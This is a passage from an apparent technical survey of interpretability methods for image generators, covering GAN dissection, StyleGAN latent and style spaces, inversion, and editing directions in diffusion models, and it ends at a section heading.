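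They generated images and ran a separate segmentation network on them, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes or to various parts and materials. For each channel, they enlarged its map of values to the size of the image, kept the positions above a threshold, and compared this region $A$ with the region $B$ that the segmentation network had marked as, say, tree. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

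$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the channel's region covers 80 pixels, the tree covers 100 and they share 60, the union has 120 pixels and the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues pooled the pixel counts over many images and counted any score above 0.05 as a match, which is a low bar. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables.

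In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, the first layer had almost no channels that matched objects. Most object channels were in layers 4 to 7, while layers from the tenth on mainly matched materials, edges and colours. Knowing what a direction represents in one layer therefore reveals little about what the same direction represents in another, so researchers have to repeat the analysis for each layer.

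As a check, human annotators described what the 512 channels in one layer responded to. They largely agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. Some of the remaining channels had a clear pattern that the segmentation network had no class for, such as white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. The network also mistakenly detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older GAN.

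### Switching objects off and on

A channel that matches trees need not cause them. Bau and colleagues therefore forced groups of channels to zero, or to the average value they have where the object is present, and let the later layers finish the image. They measured the effect on an object class $c$ as

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ marks the presence of the object in the segmented image. Objects tended to depend on several channels, so an optimisation procedure searched for the 20 with the largest joint effect.

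Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that switching off 20 tree channels removed more than half of the tree pixels from generated church scenes. The generator replaced the trees with plausible parts of the building behind them. People, curtains and windows could mostly be removed from conference rooms in the same way, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

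The 2018 study suggests that some objects are optional in a scene and others define it, so a generator trained on bedrooms has learned always to include a window. Tables and chairs may instead have survived because the experiment removed only 20 channels in every case and the remaining channels could still draw them, as in the hydra effect. Common objects can have many more than 20 channels, and a living-room generator had 65 for sofas in one layer. In the 2020 study, a threshold on one window channel predicted with 78 percent accuracy whether a generated kitchen had a large window, but some windows appeared while the channel was inactive.

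The most practical use of switching channels off was to repair images. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 channels whose strongest responses coincided with visible flaws. Setting these channels to zero reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. The test used images that activated the faulty channels strongly, so the improvement for an average image would be smaller.

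Switching channels on gave a less predictable result. Bau and colleagues inserted the same 20 door channels, at the same values, at single positions in church scenes. A door often appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was a window or bricks, and its size, material and orientation suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

To find out what happened to the failed doors, Bau and colleagues followed the edit through the later layers. The change generally grew until layer 12, but it had less effect on the final layers near trees and sky than near buildings. The later layers either developed the edit into a door or suppressed it, depending on the surroundings. They left open how the suppression works. The only copy of the edit has to pass through every layer, unlike in a transformer.

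These interventions closely resemble activation patching and steering, and they worked without a residual stream. The segmentation network supplied the labels that the GAN's outputs lack. It also limited what the search could find, because a channel gets a label only if it responds to something that appears in the images and that the network can recognise.

### Measuring what is missing

Dissection therefore misses objects that the generator omits. If a generator never draws people, no channel can match people, even if some unused channel could draw them. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead compared the generator's output with its training data by segmenting 10,000 images from each and measuring the average area that each object class covered.

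A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. The generators drew the rest of the scene as if the missing objects had never been there, rather than drawing them blurred or distorted, so the images looked good on average. Rarity does not fully explain these omissions, because the church generator drew too few people even though people are more common in the photographs than fountains, which it did draw.

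To compare models, the study combined the differences into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the average areas in generated and training images, and the matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the areas vary together. For bedroom images, the distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart. StyleGAN therefore still differed measurably from the data, though much less than the other two models, and it drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

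These statistics show that people are missing overall, but not which pictures should have included them. Studying how the generator handles a real photograph of a church with people could show this, but the photograph has no activations in the generator until someone finds an input that reproduces it, a problem known as inversion. For the 15-layer Progressive GAN, searching for a suitable $z$ gave poor reconstructions even of the generator's own images.

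Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by searching for activations at an intermediate layer instead. The later layers can produce every image the whole generator can, and probably others, so if they can't reproduce a person, the whole generator can't either. For images made by the generator, the method achieved a correlation above 99 percent. In reconstructions of real photographs, large human figures disappeared and the church remained.

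The reasoning is sound if the search finds the best activations available. The search is accurate on generated images, which makes this plausible, but photographs may need activations far from those the generator normally computes, and the search penalised large departures from its starting point. Still, the reconstructions and the statistics together make a strong case that the objects are outside the generator's range, not just missing from an unlucky sample.

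### From missing objects to missing concepts

All three studies by Bau's group came before diffusion models became the dominant image generators. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) addressed their dependence on a fixed list of object classes by matching channels in GANs with units in image classifiers and other vision networks, using 1,600 generated images. It kept pairs that were among each other's five closest matches by correlation and typically found around 50 shared concepts, some of which, such as contours and shading, would not appear in a list of objects. The method needs no segmentation labels, but it can only find channels that respond to generated images.

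Other work made omissions easier to detect or reduce. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reconstructed 50,000 training photographs and used the errors to show that its training method covered more of the data than ordinary GAN training. *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (2023) introduced a statistical test for missing classes. In one trial, researchers withheld up to eight classes from a StyleGAN2 model's samples, and the test responded to the omissions better than earlier measures did.

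In the closest successor to the 2019 study, *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bohacek, Fel and colleagues compared 10,000 captioned photographs with images that four diffusion models generated from the same captions. They passed both sets through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on its activations. The autoencoder replaces the segmentation network and its 336 classes, but the method does not examine the internals of the image generators.

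For each concept $k$, Bohacek and colleagues define a score that they interpret as

$$\delta(k) = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(k)}{p_{\text{data}}(k) + p_{\text{gen}}(k)}$$

This is the ideal discriminator's formula with real and generated images swapped. The densities of 0.02 and 0.005 from the earlier example would give a score of 0.2. A concept counts as suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wood textures.

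Suppression was more common than exaggeration in all four models, and rare concepts tended to have the largest errors. The scores of two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two models was below 0.5. Some omissions therefore seem to depend on the model as well as on the data. The method can't detect concepts that DINOv2 represents poorly, so it reduces the problem of an incomplete vocabulary but doesn't eliminate it.

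### What discriminators represent

In principle, a GAN's discriminator could detect what the generator omits, since an ideal discriminator compares real and generated images everywhere. Few of the studies above use it this way. The 2018 study examined the generator because it has to represent everything needed to imitate the data, while a discriminator only has to represent differences between real and generated images.

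Discriminators contain recognisable features. The 2015 paper that probed for windows also found discriminator features that responded to beds and windows, while features in a randomly initialised network responded to nothing meaningful. In a GAN for particle-physics images, *Learning Particle Physics by Example* (2017) applied the discriminator's filters to the difference between the average training image and the average generated one. The results highlighted the regions that helped distinguish the two kinds of image, which comes close to reading the generator's errors from the discriminator. But an average image can hide the absence of a rare object.

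*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason for caution when probing discriminators. It concludes that if a GAN is trained successfully and its discriminator ends in a linear map, the part of the features that affects the map's output is the same for all real images. The rest of the features can still differ between real images, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that they do. A probe might therefore distinguish beds from windows using information that has no effect on the discriminator's output.

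In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the scores that StyleGAN3's discriminator, trained on photographs of faces, gave its own training images. Scores rose with brightness and redness. Raters judged 74 percent of the 100 highest-scoring faces to be white and none to be Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring. On a separate set of 1,043 labelled faces, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest.

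Grissom and colleagues call the discriminator's preference for some colours pathological because it does not follow their frequency in the training data. Pink hair, for example, was rare but appeared in many of the top-scoring images. An ideal discriminator's scores would not follow that frequency either. If pink hair occurred in 0.1 percent of real faces and 0.01 percent of generated ones, its ideal score would be 0.91, well above the 0.5 for a common hair colour that the generator draws at the right rate. The high scores could therefore come from a quirk of the discriminator, or they could correctly reflect features that the generator draws too rarely. Telling these apart would require measuring the same properties in the generator's images, but Grissom and colleagues compared the scores only with real photographs.

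Dissecting the discriminator would be a more direct way to look for omitted objects. This avoids both practical obstacles, because the discriminator's normal inputs include real photographs, which researchers can label in advance. If a church GAN's discriminator had channels for people that raised its output, and its generator drew none, researchers could see the omission inside the GAN.

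## StyleGAN: several candidate spaces for one set of image attributes

Bau's group searched for objects in a generator's channels. A larger body of work edits the generator's input instead, looking for directions that make a face older or turn a car around. Much of it concerns StyleGAN, a 2018 generator from Nvidia, and its successor StyleGAN2. Such directions exist, and many are nearly straight, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. But StyleGAN has four spaces to search, and the same edit can behave differently in each.

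### From the random vector to the styles

In most GANs the random vector $z$ enters at the first layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, split the generator into two networks. The mapping network, an eight-layer MLP, turns the 512 numbers of $z$ into another 512 numbers, $w = f(z)$. The synthesis network, which has 18 convolutional layers, generates the image from $w$ and a learned constant that is the same for every image. Only $w$ differs from one image to the next, apart from random noise that affects details such as the placement of single hairs.

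Each layer $l$ reads $w$ through its own learned map, $s_l = A_l w + b_l$. The numbers in $s_l$, called styles, set the strength of the layer's channels. In the original StyleGAN, a channel $x_i$ becomes

$$x_i' = a_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + c_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the image, and the scale $a_i$ and offset $c_i$ come from $s_l$. The normalisation erases the channel's earlier mean and scale, so each style affects one convolution before the next style overrides it. StyleGAN2 has only scales, which it applies to the convolution weights.

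A researcher can intervene at any point on this path. For a StyleGAN2 that draws images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the options are:

| Space | What a point in it specifies | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random vector | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate copy of $w$ for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| StyleSpace | one scale for each channel | 9,088 |

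Separate copies of $w$ are useful because the layers affect different aspects of the image. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the coarsest layers from one face to another, the second face took on the pose, face shape and glasses of the first. Copying the styles of the finest layers transferred mainly the colours.

### Why z mixes attributes and w can separate them

The entries of $z$ are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the probability of a vector depends only on its length. Rotating all the vectors leaves the distribution unchanged, so statistics of $z$ alone cannot be used to distinguish one direction from another. The trained network responds differently to different directions, but finding these differences requires its weights or outputs.

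The fixed distribution also forces attributes to mix. Suppose a third of the training faces are short-haired men, a third short-haired women and a third long-haired women. If the generator used one direction of $z$ for sex and a perpendicular one for hair length, sex and hair length would be independent, and a ninth of its faces would be long-haired men. The discriminator would learn to reject these faces, so training has to tilt or bend the mapping from $z$ to the attributes until the generator stops producing them.

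$w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where long-haired men would be and still keep sex and hair length on straight, separate directions. Karras and colleagues expect training to encourage this because they think realistic images should be easier to generate from a code that keeps attributes separate.

They tested the idea by fitting a linear classifier for each of 40 attributes and combining the remaining uncertainty into one score:

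$$\exp\Big(\sum_i H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

Here $X_i$ is the class the linear classifier predicts, $Y_i$ is the label from a separate image classifier, and $H$ is the entropy remaining in $Y_i$ once $X_i$ is known. A score of 1 would mean perfect linear separation. An ordinary generator scored 10.78 in $z$, and the final StyleGAN scored 3.79 in $w$. Adding a mapping network to the ordinary generator gave 6.52 in $w$ but 170.29 in $z$. The mapping network can undo the mixing, so $z$ can become much more tangled than it was without one.

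The researchers' other measure was how much an image changes over small steps between two points. With the mapping network and styles alone, it was 446.2, higher than the ordinary generator's 412.0. It fell to 200.5 only after they added the noise inputs.

### A boundary from labelled faces

InterFaceGAN finds directions with the help of labels. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, developed it mainly on Progressive GAN, which has no $w$. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear boundary to the $z$ vectors of 70 percent of them. If $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the edit is

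$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

This is a linear probe whose weights also serve as a steering vector. The boundaries correctly classified 95.6 to 100 percent of the held-out high- and low-scoring faces, but only 75.3 to 90.3 percent of faces in general, many of which are ambiguous. Moving $z$ more than about 5 units from the boundary, where random vectors almost never lie, turned the face into a different person.

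If an attribute's score is linear in $z$, the cosine between two directions should equal the correlation between the two attributes in the generated images. The figures nearly match. For age and gender, the cosine was 0.49 and the correlation 0.42, and for gender and glasses they were 0.52 and 0.47. An edit for age therefore also tends to make the face more male. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtracted the part of the age direction $n_1$ that lies along the gender direction $n_2$:

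$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

Subtracting the overlap between two attribute directions worked in $z$ but not in StyleGAN's $w$. Directions in $w$ were generally cleaner, especially for large edits, but in one example the age direction added glasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract. If the presence of glasses depended linearly on $w$, a perpendicular step could not have added them. The boundary evidently separates typical faces with and without glasses but misses some of what makes the generator draw them.

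### Directions from variance and from weights

Two other methods need no labels. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) sampled many vectors $w$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary most. With these directions as the columns of $V$, an edit is $w' = w + Vx$, where each entry of $x$ sets how far to move along one direction. The method would find no useful directions in $z$, because $z$ varies equally in every direction. BigGAN has no $w$, so they analysed the output of its first linear layer and used regression to find the corresponding directions in $z$.

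The first 20 components contained all the large changes in shape and viewpoint, and the later ones changed appearance and detail. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components of a cat image and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything about the image changed.

Single components often mixed several attributes. One component turned the head and also changed the apparent gender, but applying it to only the first three layers, an edit in W+, produced a fairly pure rotation. Other attributes remained mixed, and making a car sportier also put it on an open road. The edit for wrinkles had no significant effect on a child's face, so its effect depends on the rest of the image, as the effect of Bau's door channels did.

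SeFa, which Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced, generates no samples at all. The first operation on the input has the form $y = Az + b$, so an edit $\alpha n$ changes its result by $\alpha A n$ for every image. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that produce the largest change:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \|An\|^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, the method stacks the matrices $A_l$ of the chosen layers and edits $w$ instead of $z$. The computation takes less than a second per model.

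*OptGAN* (2022) points out that the two methods are similar, since GANSpace applies principal component analysis to the vectors and SeFa roughly applies it to the weights. Both favour directions with large effects, whether or not these have names. SeFa failed to find a direction for glasses in Progressive GAN, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses changing a face only slightly. The closest it found was its gender direction, which raised the gender score by 0.55 and the glasses score by only 0.09. Raters comparing the two methods on StyleGAN judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59 percent of cases.

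People still have to look at the edited images to name the directions. The 2025 survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* makes the same point about learned editing directions in general. It also describes methods that follow curved paths instead of straight ones.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for attributes in the scales themselves. To find the channels for grey hair, for instance, they took 10 to 30 images of grey-haired people and measured how far each channel's scale was from its average, in standard deviations. They ranked the channels by

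$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

where $\mu_u^e$ is the mean deviation of channel $u$ over the examples and $\sigma_u^e$ is its spread. A high value means that the channel deviates by a similar amount in all of them. With 1,000 examples per attribute, they found at least one suitable channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel worked. The other ten, such as "young" and "chubby", had no clean single channel. Youth involves wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, each of which had its own.

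A second search used no attribute examples. It compared the image region each scale affects with the regions that a segmentation network had marked. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 scales that act on feature maps consistently affected one kind of region, mostly clothes or hair. The share was 15.3 percent for cars and 7.8 percent for bedrooms, so the results for faces may not fully carry over to more varied scenes. The face model's other 3,040 scales act on the conversion to colours, and none had a local effect.

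To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues trained regressors to predict the attributes from each one, then computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement measures whether each dimension captures at most one attribute. Completeness measures whether each attribute depends on at most one dimension. Informativeness measures how accurately the regressors predict the attributes.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
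|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a separate test on other images, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and StyleSpace scored 0.63. The low informativeness of $z$ means that the attributes are harder to read from it, not that they are missing, since $z$ determines $w$ and therefore the face.

The first two columns are less fair to $z$ and $w$, because they contain scores for single dimensions, not directions. A space could have a perfect direction for every attribute and still score badly if those directions did not line up with its axes. The axes of $w$ are as arbitrary as those of a residual stream, because one could rotate $w$ and adjust the maps $A_l$ to match. Each scale in StyleSpace, by contrast, acts on one specific channel.

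### Adding a smile

A small example shows how an edit in $w$ spreads. Suppose $w$ has two numbers and the synthesis network has three scales, one for the corners of the mouth, one for the size of the eyes and one for the colour of the hair:

$$s_{\text{mouth}} = 0.5w_1 + w_2, \qquad s_{\text{eyes}} = 0.5w_2, \qquad s_{\text{hair}} = w_1 - 0.5w_2$$

If a probe gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the direction for smiling, an edit of strength 2 adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to $w$. The mouth scale rises by 2.2, but the eye scale also rises by 0.8 and the hair scale by 0.4. In StyleSpace, an edit can add 2.2 to the mouth scale without changing the other two.

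No edit in $w$ could do the same, because keeping the eyes fixed requires leaving $w_2$ unchanged, and keeping the hair fixed then requires leaving $w_1$ unchanged too. In the real StyleGAN2, 512 numbers determine 9,088 scales, so changing a single scale will usually produce a combination that no $w$ could. StyleSpace edits are precise because they are not limited to the styles that the mapping network can produce.

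In the real face model, the scale for smiling is channel 501 of layer 6. Wu and colleagues list the size of the face or eyes as related attributes. They measured the side effects of edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick, but not of this one. Changing one channel altered other attributes less, on average, than an InterFaceGAN or GANSpace edit of the same strength. InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes produced a different person, and GANSpace's grey-hair edit aged the rest of the face.

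The closest figures for smiling come from $z$ in Progressive GAN, where Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 faces along each direction. InterFaceGAN's smile direction raised the smile score by 0.60 and changed the scores for pose, gender, age and glasses by at most 0.07. SeFa's smile direction also raised the age score by 0.15 and lowered the glasses score by 0.16. However, smiling is easy to separate from age and gender because people of any age or gender smile. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction raised the gender score (by 0.37) more than the glasses score (by 0.24).

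All these side effects are measured as changes in the scores of image classifiers, which have learned correlations of their own. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier may not detect lipstick on a man's face. They therefore compared scores before and after an edit instead of relying on the classifier's yes-or-no output, but if a classifier confuses two attributes, this comparison can still indicate false side effects or miss real ones.

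### Photographs that are hard to edit

Editing a photograph with a GAN starts with inversion, the search for an input from which the generator reproduces the photograph. Researchers either optimise the input directly or train a second network, an encoder, to predict it. Like Bau's group, Shen and colleagues got poor inversion results on Progressive GAN. Given a photograph of an East Asian person, inversion tended to return a Western face.

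The larger spaces can reproduce more. Wu and colleagues found that StyleSpace reconstructed images most accurately, followed by W+ and then W. When they edited the reconstructions, the order reversed, with W producing the most natural images and StyleSpace the worst artefacts.

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, traced this to the distance from W. The 18 vectors in a W+ point may differ from one another, unlike those in a normal input, and each may be a vector that the mapping network would never produce. The researchers generated a car from a normal $w$, then found a point in W+ that gave almost the same picture. Edits that worked on the first input distorted the picture from the second. Two inputs can thus produce nearly the same image but respond differently to the same steering vector, so the direction has its intended effect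 only near the inputs seen in training.

To control the distance, Tov and colleagues trained an encoder to output one vector $w$ and an offset for each further layer, $(w, w + \Delta_1, \dots, w + \Delta_{17})$. A penalty kept the offsets small. A discriminator compared the encoder's vectors with real outputs of the mapping network, which kept each layer's vector similar to those outputs. They then compared this encoder with one that had neither constraint and asked 87 people which edited images looked more realistic.

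| Images | Reconstruction error, unconstrained | Reconstruction error, near W | Raters who preferred the edits near W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 86.5% |

The error measures perceptual difference from the photograph. For faces and horses, better edits came with less faithful copies, but for cars there was no measurable loss of fidelity. The automatic measures of realism did not match the raters' judgements or each other. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for example, was better for the unconstrained encoder on edited faces. Tov and colleagues argue that this metric is a poor test of how natural an image looks because it also penalises inaccurate copying. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mainly from the human raters, whose judgements were consistent.

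*Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) also reports that optimising the input for longer on a single photograph makes the copy closer to the original but harder to edit. Wu and colleagues found a workable compromise in StyleSpace by starting from an encoder's output and optimising for only 50 steps instead of several thousand.

### How far StyleGAN is an exception

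StyleGAN is strong evidence against the claim that interpretability tools struggle outside transformers, at least for probes and steering vectors. Researchers reported vector arithmetic on GAN inputs as early as 2015, and InterFaceGAN combined probes with steering vectors in 2019, so these tools were not adapted from transformer methods. GANs also seem to be an unusually easy case among image generators. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) notes that diffusion models still lack an equally simple or powerful editing method, and *LatentGandr* (2026) finds that directions in diffusion models are less closely tied to meaningful attributes.

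StyleGAN's design helps explain why steering works so well. Every layer of the synthesis network reads the same $w$, as every layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, so an edit to $w$ reaches each layer directly. But no layer writes to $w$. It specifies the image and holds no intermediate results, so a counterpart of the logit lens would have nothing to decode.

For the same reason, a direction in $w$ shows which image attribute can be controlled, but not how the generator produces it. The smile channel comes closer to an explanation because it identifies one layer and one feature map, but it does not show how the later layers turn a stronger feature map into raised corners of the mouth and narrower eyes. Removing units, as Bau's group did, tests which channels are needed for an object, but it does not show the steps of the computation either.

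StyleGAN also has no single space that is best for every purpose. Edits in W look natural, but W cannot reproduce many photographs. StyleSpace has the cleanest channels but is the easiest to push outside the range of normal inputs. In a transformer, by contrast, the residual stream is the natural place to compare findings about different components.

Sparse autoencoders might be a promising way to examine the synthesis network's activations, but two narrow preprint searches found no study that had tried this. One search covered sparse autoencoders on GANs since June 2024, and the other covered work on the input space of R3GAN, a recent GAN, since January 2025. Such a study may exist under other terms. The nearest result was *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders on compressed representations of sound and relates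 the learned features to pitch, loudness and timbre.

A dictionary learned from $w$ will probably be less useful than one learned from a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder needs features that are absent from most inputs, but every face has a pose, an age and a skin tone. Härkönen and colleagues also found that the first 100 principal components of $w$ are enough to describe a face's overall appearance, so there is little sign that $w$ has many more features than dimensions. The feature maps inside the synthesis network are a better target, particularly in a model of varied scenes, where a given object appears in only some images.

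## Diffusion models: editing the middle of a denoising U-Net

A GAN's generator produces an image in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model runs one network up to a thousand times per image, each time on a slightly less noisy version of the picture. Diffusion models also have no built-in counterpart to StyleGAN's latent space W. In 2022, researchers found a substitute in the middle of the network, but their method had to repeat each edit at hundreds of steps.

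### Predicting noise and removing it

Developers train a diffusion model on images to which they have added noise. If $x_0$ is a clean image, its noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;n$$

where $n$ contains an independent normal random number for every pixel and colour. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step $T$, often 1,000, where hardly anything but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $n$. Its prediction $\epsilon_t$ also gives a prediction of the clean image, which follows from solving the formula for $x_0$:

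$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and counts down to $x_0$. In the common deterministic version, DDIM, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_t$$

The first term is the predicted clean image, slightly scaled down. The second term adds back most of the predicted noise, so it points back towards the noisy image. Suppose one pixel has the value 1, $\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the network predicts a noise value of 1. The predicted clean value is $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. If $\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.65, the pixel's next value is $0.806 \times 0.5 + 0.592 \times 1 \approx 0.995$, so a single step barely changes it.

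DDIM is deterministic once the starting noise is set, so a researcher can run it backwards from a photograph to find noise that reproduces the photograph almost exactly. This largely removes the inversion problem that makes real photographs hard to edit with GANs.

### What passes from one step to the next

The network that predicts the noise is often a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net turns the image into smaller maps with more channels, and the second half enlarges them again. In a typical model for images of 256 by 256 pixels, the middle layer has 8 by 8 positions and 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as the image has. Skip connections copy feature maps from the first half to the layers of matching size in the second half, so information can bypass the middle.

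In standard sampling, the network recomputes all its activations at every step, and only the partly denoised image $x_{t-1}$ passes to the next one. A change to the middle layer at step 600 can therefore affect step 599 only through the image, whereas an LSTM's cell state would carry the edit forward directly. To keep pushing a diffusion model's activations, a researcher has to edit them again at each step, much as ordinary steering of a language model adds its vector at every token.

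The image itself has something in common with a residual stream. Substituting $P_t$ into the sampling step gives

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_t, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Each step rescales the image and adds a multiple of the network's output. The predicted clean image $P_t$ also works rather like a logit lens, since it translates an intermediate state into the form of the final output. But that form is pixels, which aren't labeled the way a language model's tokens are.

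### Why a change to the noise estimate nearly cancels

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, wanted to edit images without retraining the model. Changing the starting noise $x_T$ gave distorted or wrong results, and adding a shift to the noise estimate at each step had almost no effect.

They explain the second failure with the two terms of the sampling step. In the pixel example, raising the noise estimate by 0.1 lowers the first term by 0.0605 and raises the second by 0.0592. The next value of the pixel changes by only −0.0013. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the shifted estimate in the first term and the original estimate in the second:

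$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(\tilde\epsilon_t) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_t$$

The same shift now changes the pixel by −0.0605, about 46 times as much. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

The cancellation does occur over one short step, but it doesn't prove that a symmetric edit must fail. What remains of the edit is scaled by $c_t$, the same factor that scales the network's whole noise estimate in the next image. An ordinary sampler turns noise into a picture by accumulating many such small contributions, so a consistent shift could accumulate too. The cancellation is also weaker over longer steps. With a common noise schedule, a sampler that takes 40 steps instead of 1,000 would go from 0.64 to about 0.71 in one step, and 15 percent of the change to the first term would remain.

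Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, did get meaningful edits while applying the change to both terms. They found that the asymmetric version amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for one. Their version runs the network only once per step instead of twice.

### Directions in the middle layer

The location of the edit also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues shifted the noise estimate directly, even with the asymmetric step, a shift fitted to one image distorted others. Editing the activations of the U-Net's middle layer, $h_t$, which they call h-space, worked better. They add a vector $\Delta h_t$ to these activations, and the second half of the network turns it into a change in the noise estimate.

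The method specifies edits in text using CLIP, a separate network that represents images and texts as vectors in one space. For a smile, training adjusts $\Delta h_t$ until the change in the image's CLIP vector points in the same direction as the change from the text "face" to the text "smiling face". A penalty keeps the edited image close to the original. In most experiments, a small network computes $\Delta h_t$ from $h_t$ and $t$, so the standard edit varies with both, unlike a fixed steering vector.

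To test whether a fixed vector would work, the edits were averaged over 20 images, and then over the steps as well. For attributes common in the training data, such as youth, both averages gave almost the same pictures as the original edits. Scaling a vector changed the strength of the attribute, and a negative scale reversed it, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the vectors for several attributes changed all of them at once. In these tests, then, a direction in h-space had largely the same effect across images and steps.

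Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Eighty people compared h-space edits with those from DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 95 percent of cases for smiling and sad faces, 77 percent for churches, and 63 percent for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. The averaged vectors also matched the original edits less well for such larger changes. The distance between $\Delta h_t$ and its average over the steps grew as sampling went on.

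Directions were harder to find when the training data was varied. Kwon and colleagues tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object. A whole orange, a cut orange and a pile of oranges had different representations in this model, so they had to collect similar images before they could find a direction.

Haas and colleagues found directions without CLIP by applying principal component analysis to the middle layer, as GANSpace does to $w$. In a model of faces, they found directions for pose, gender, age and smiling. Moving the same distance in a random direction changed the image only slightly, and moving further ruined it. They analyzed each denoising step separately and joined the matching components, so they did not test whether one vector works at every step.

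### Information that bypasses the middle

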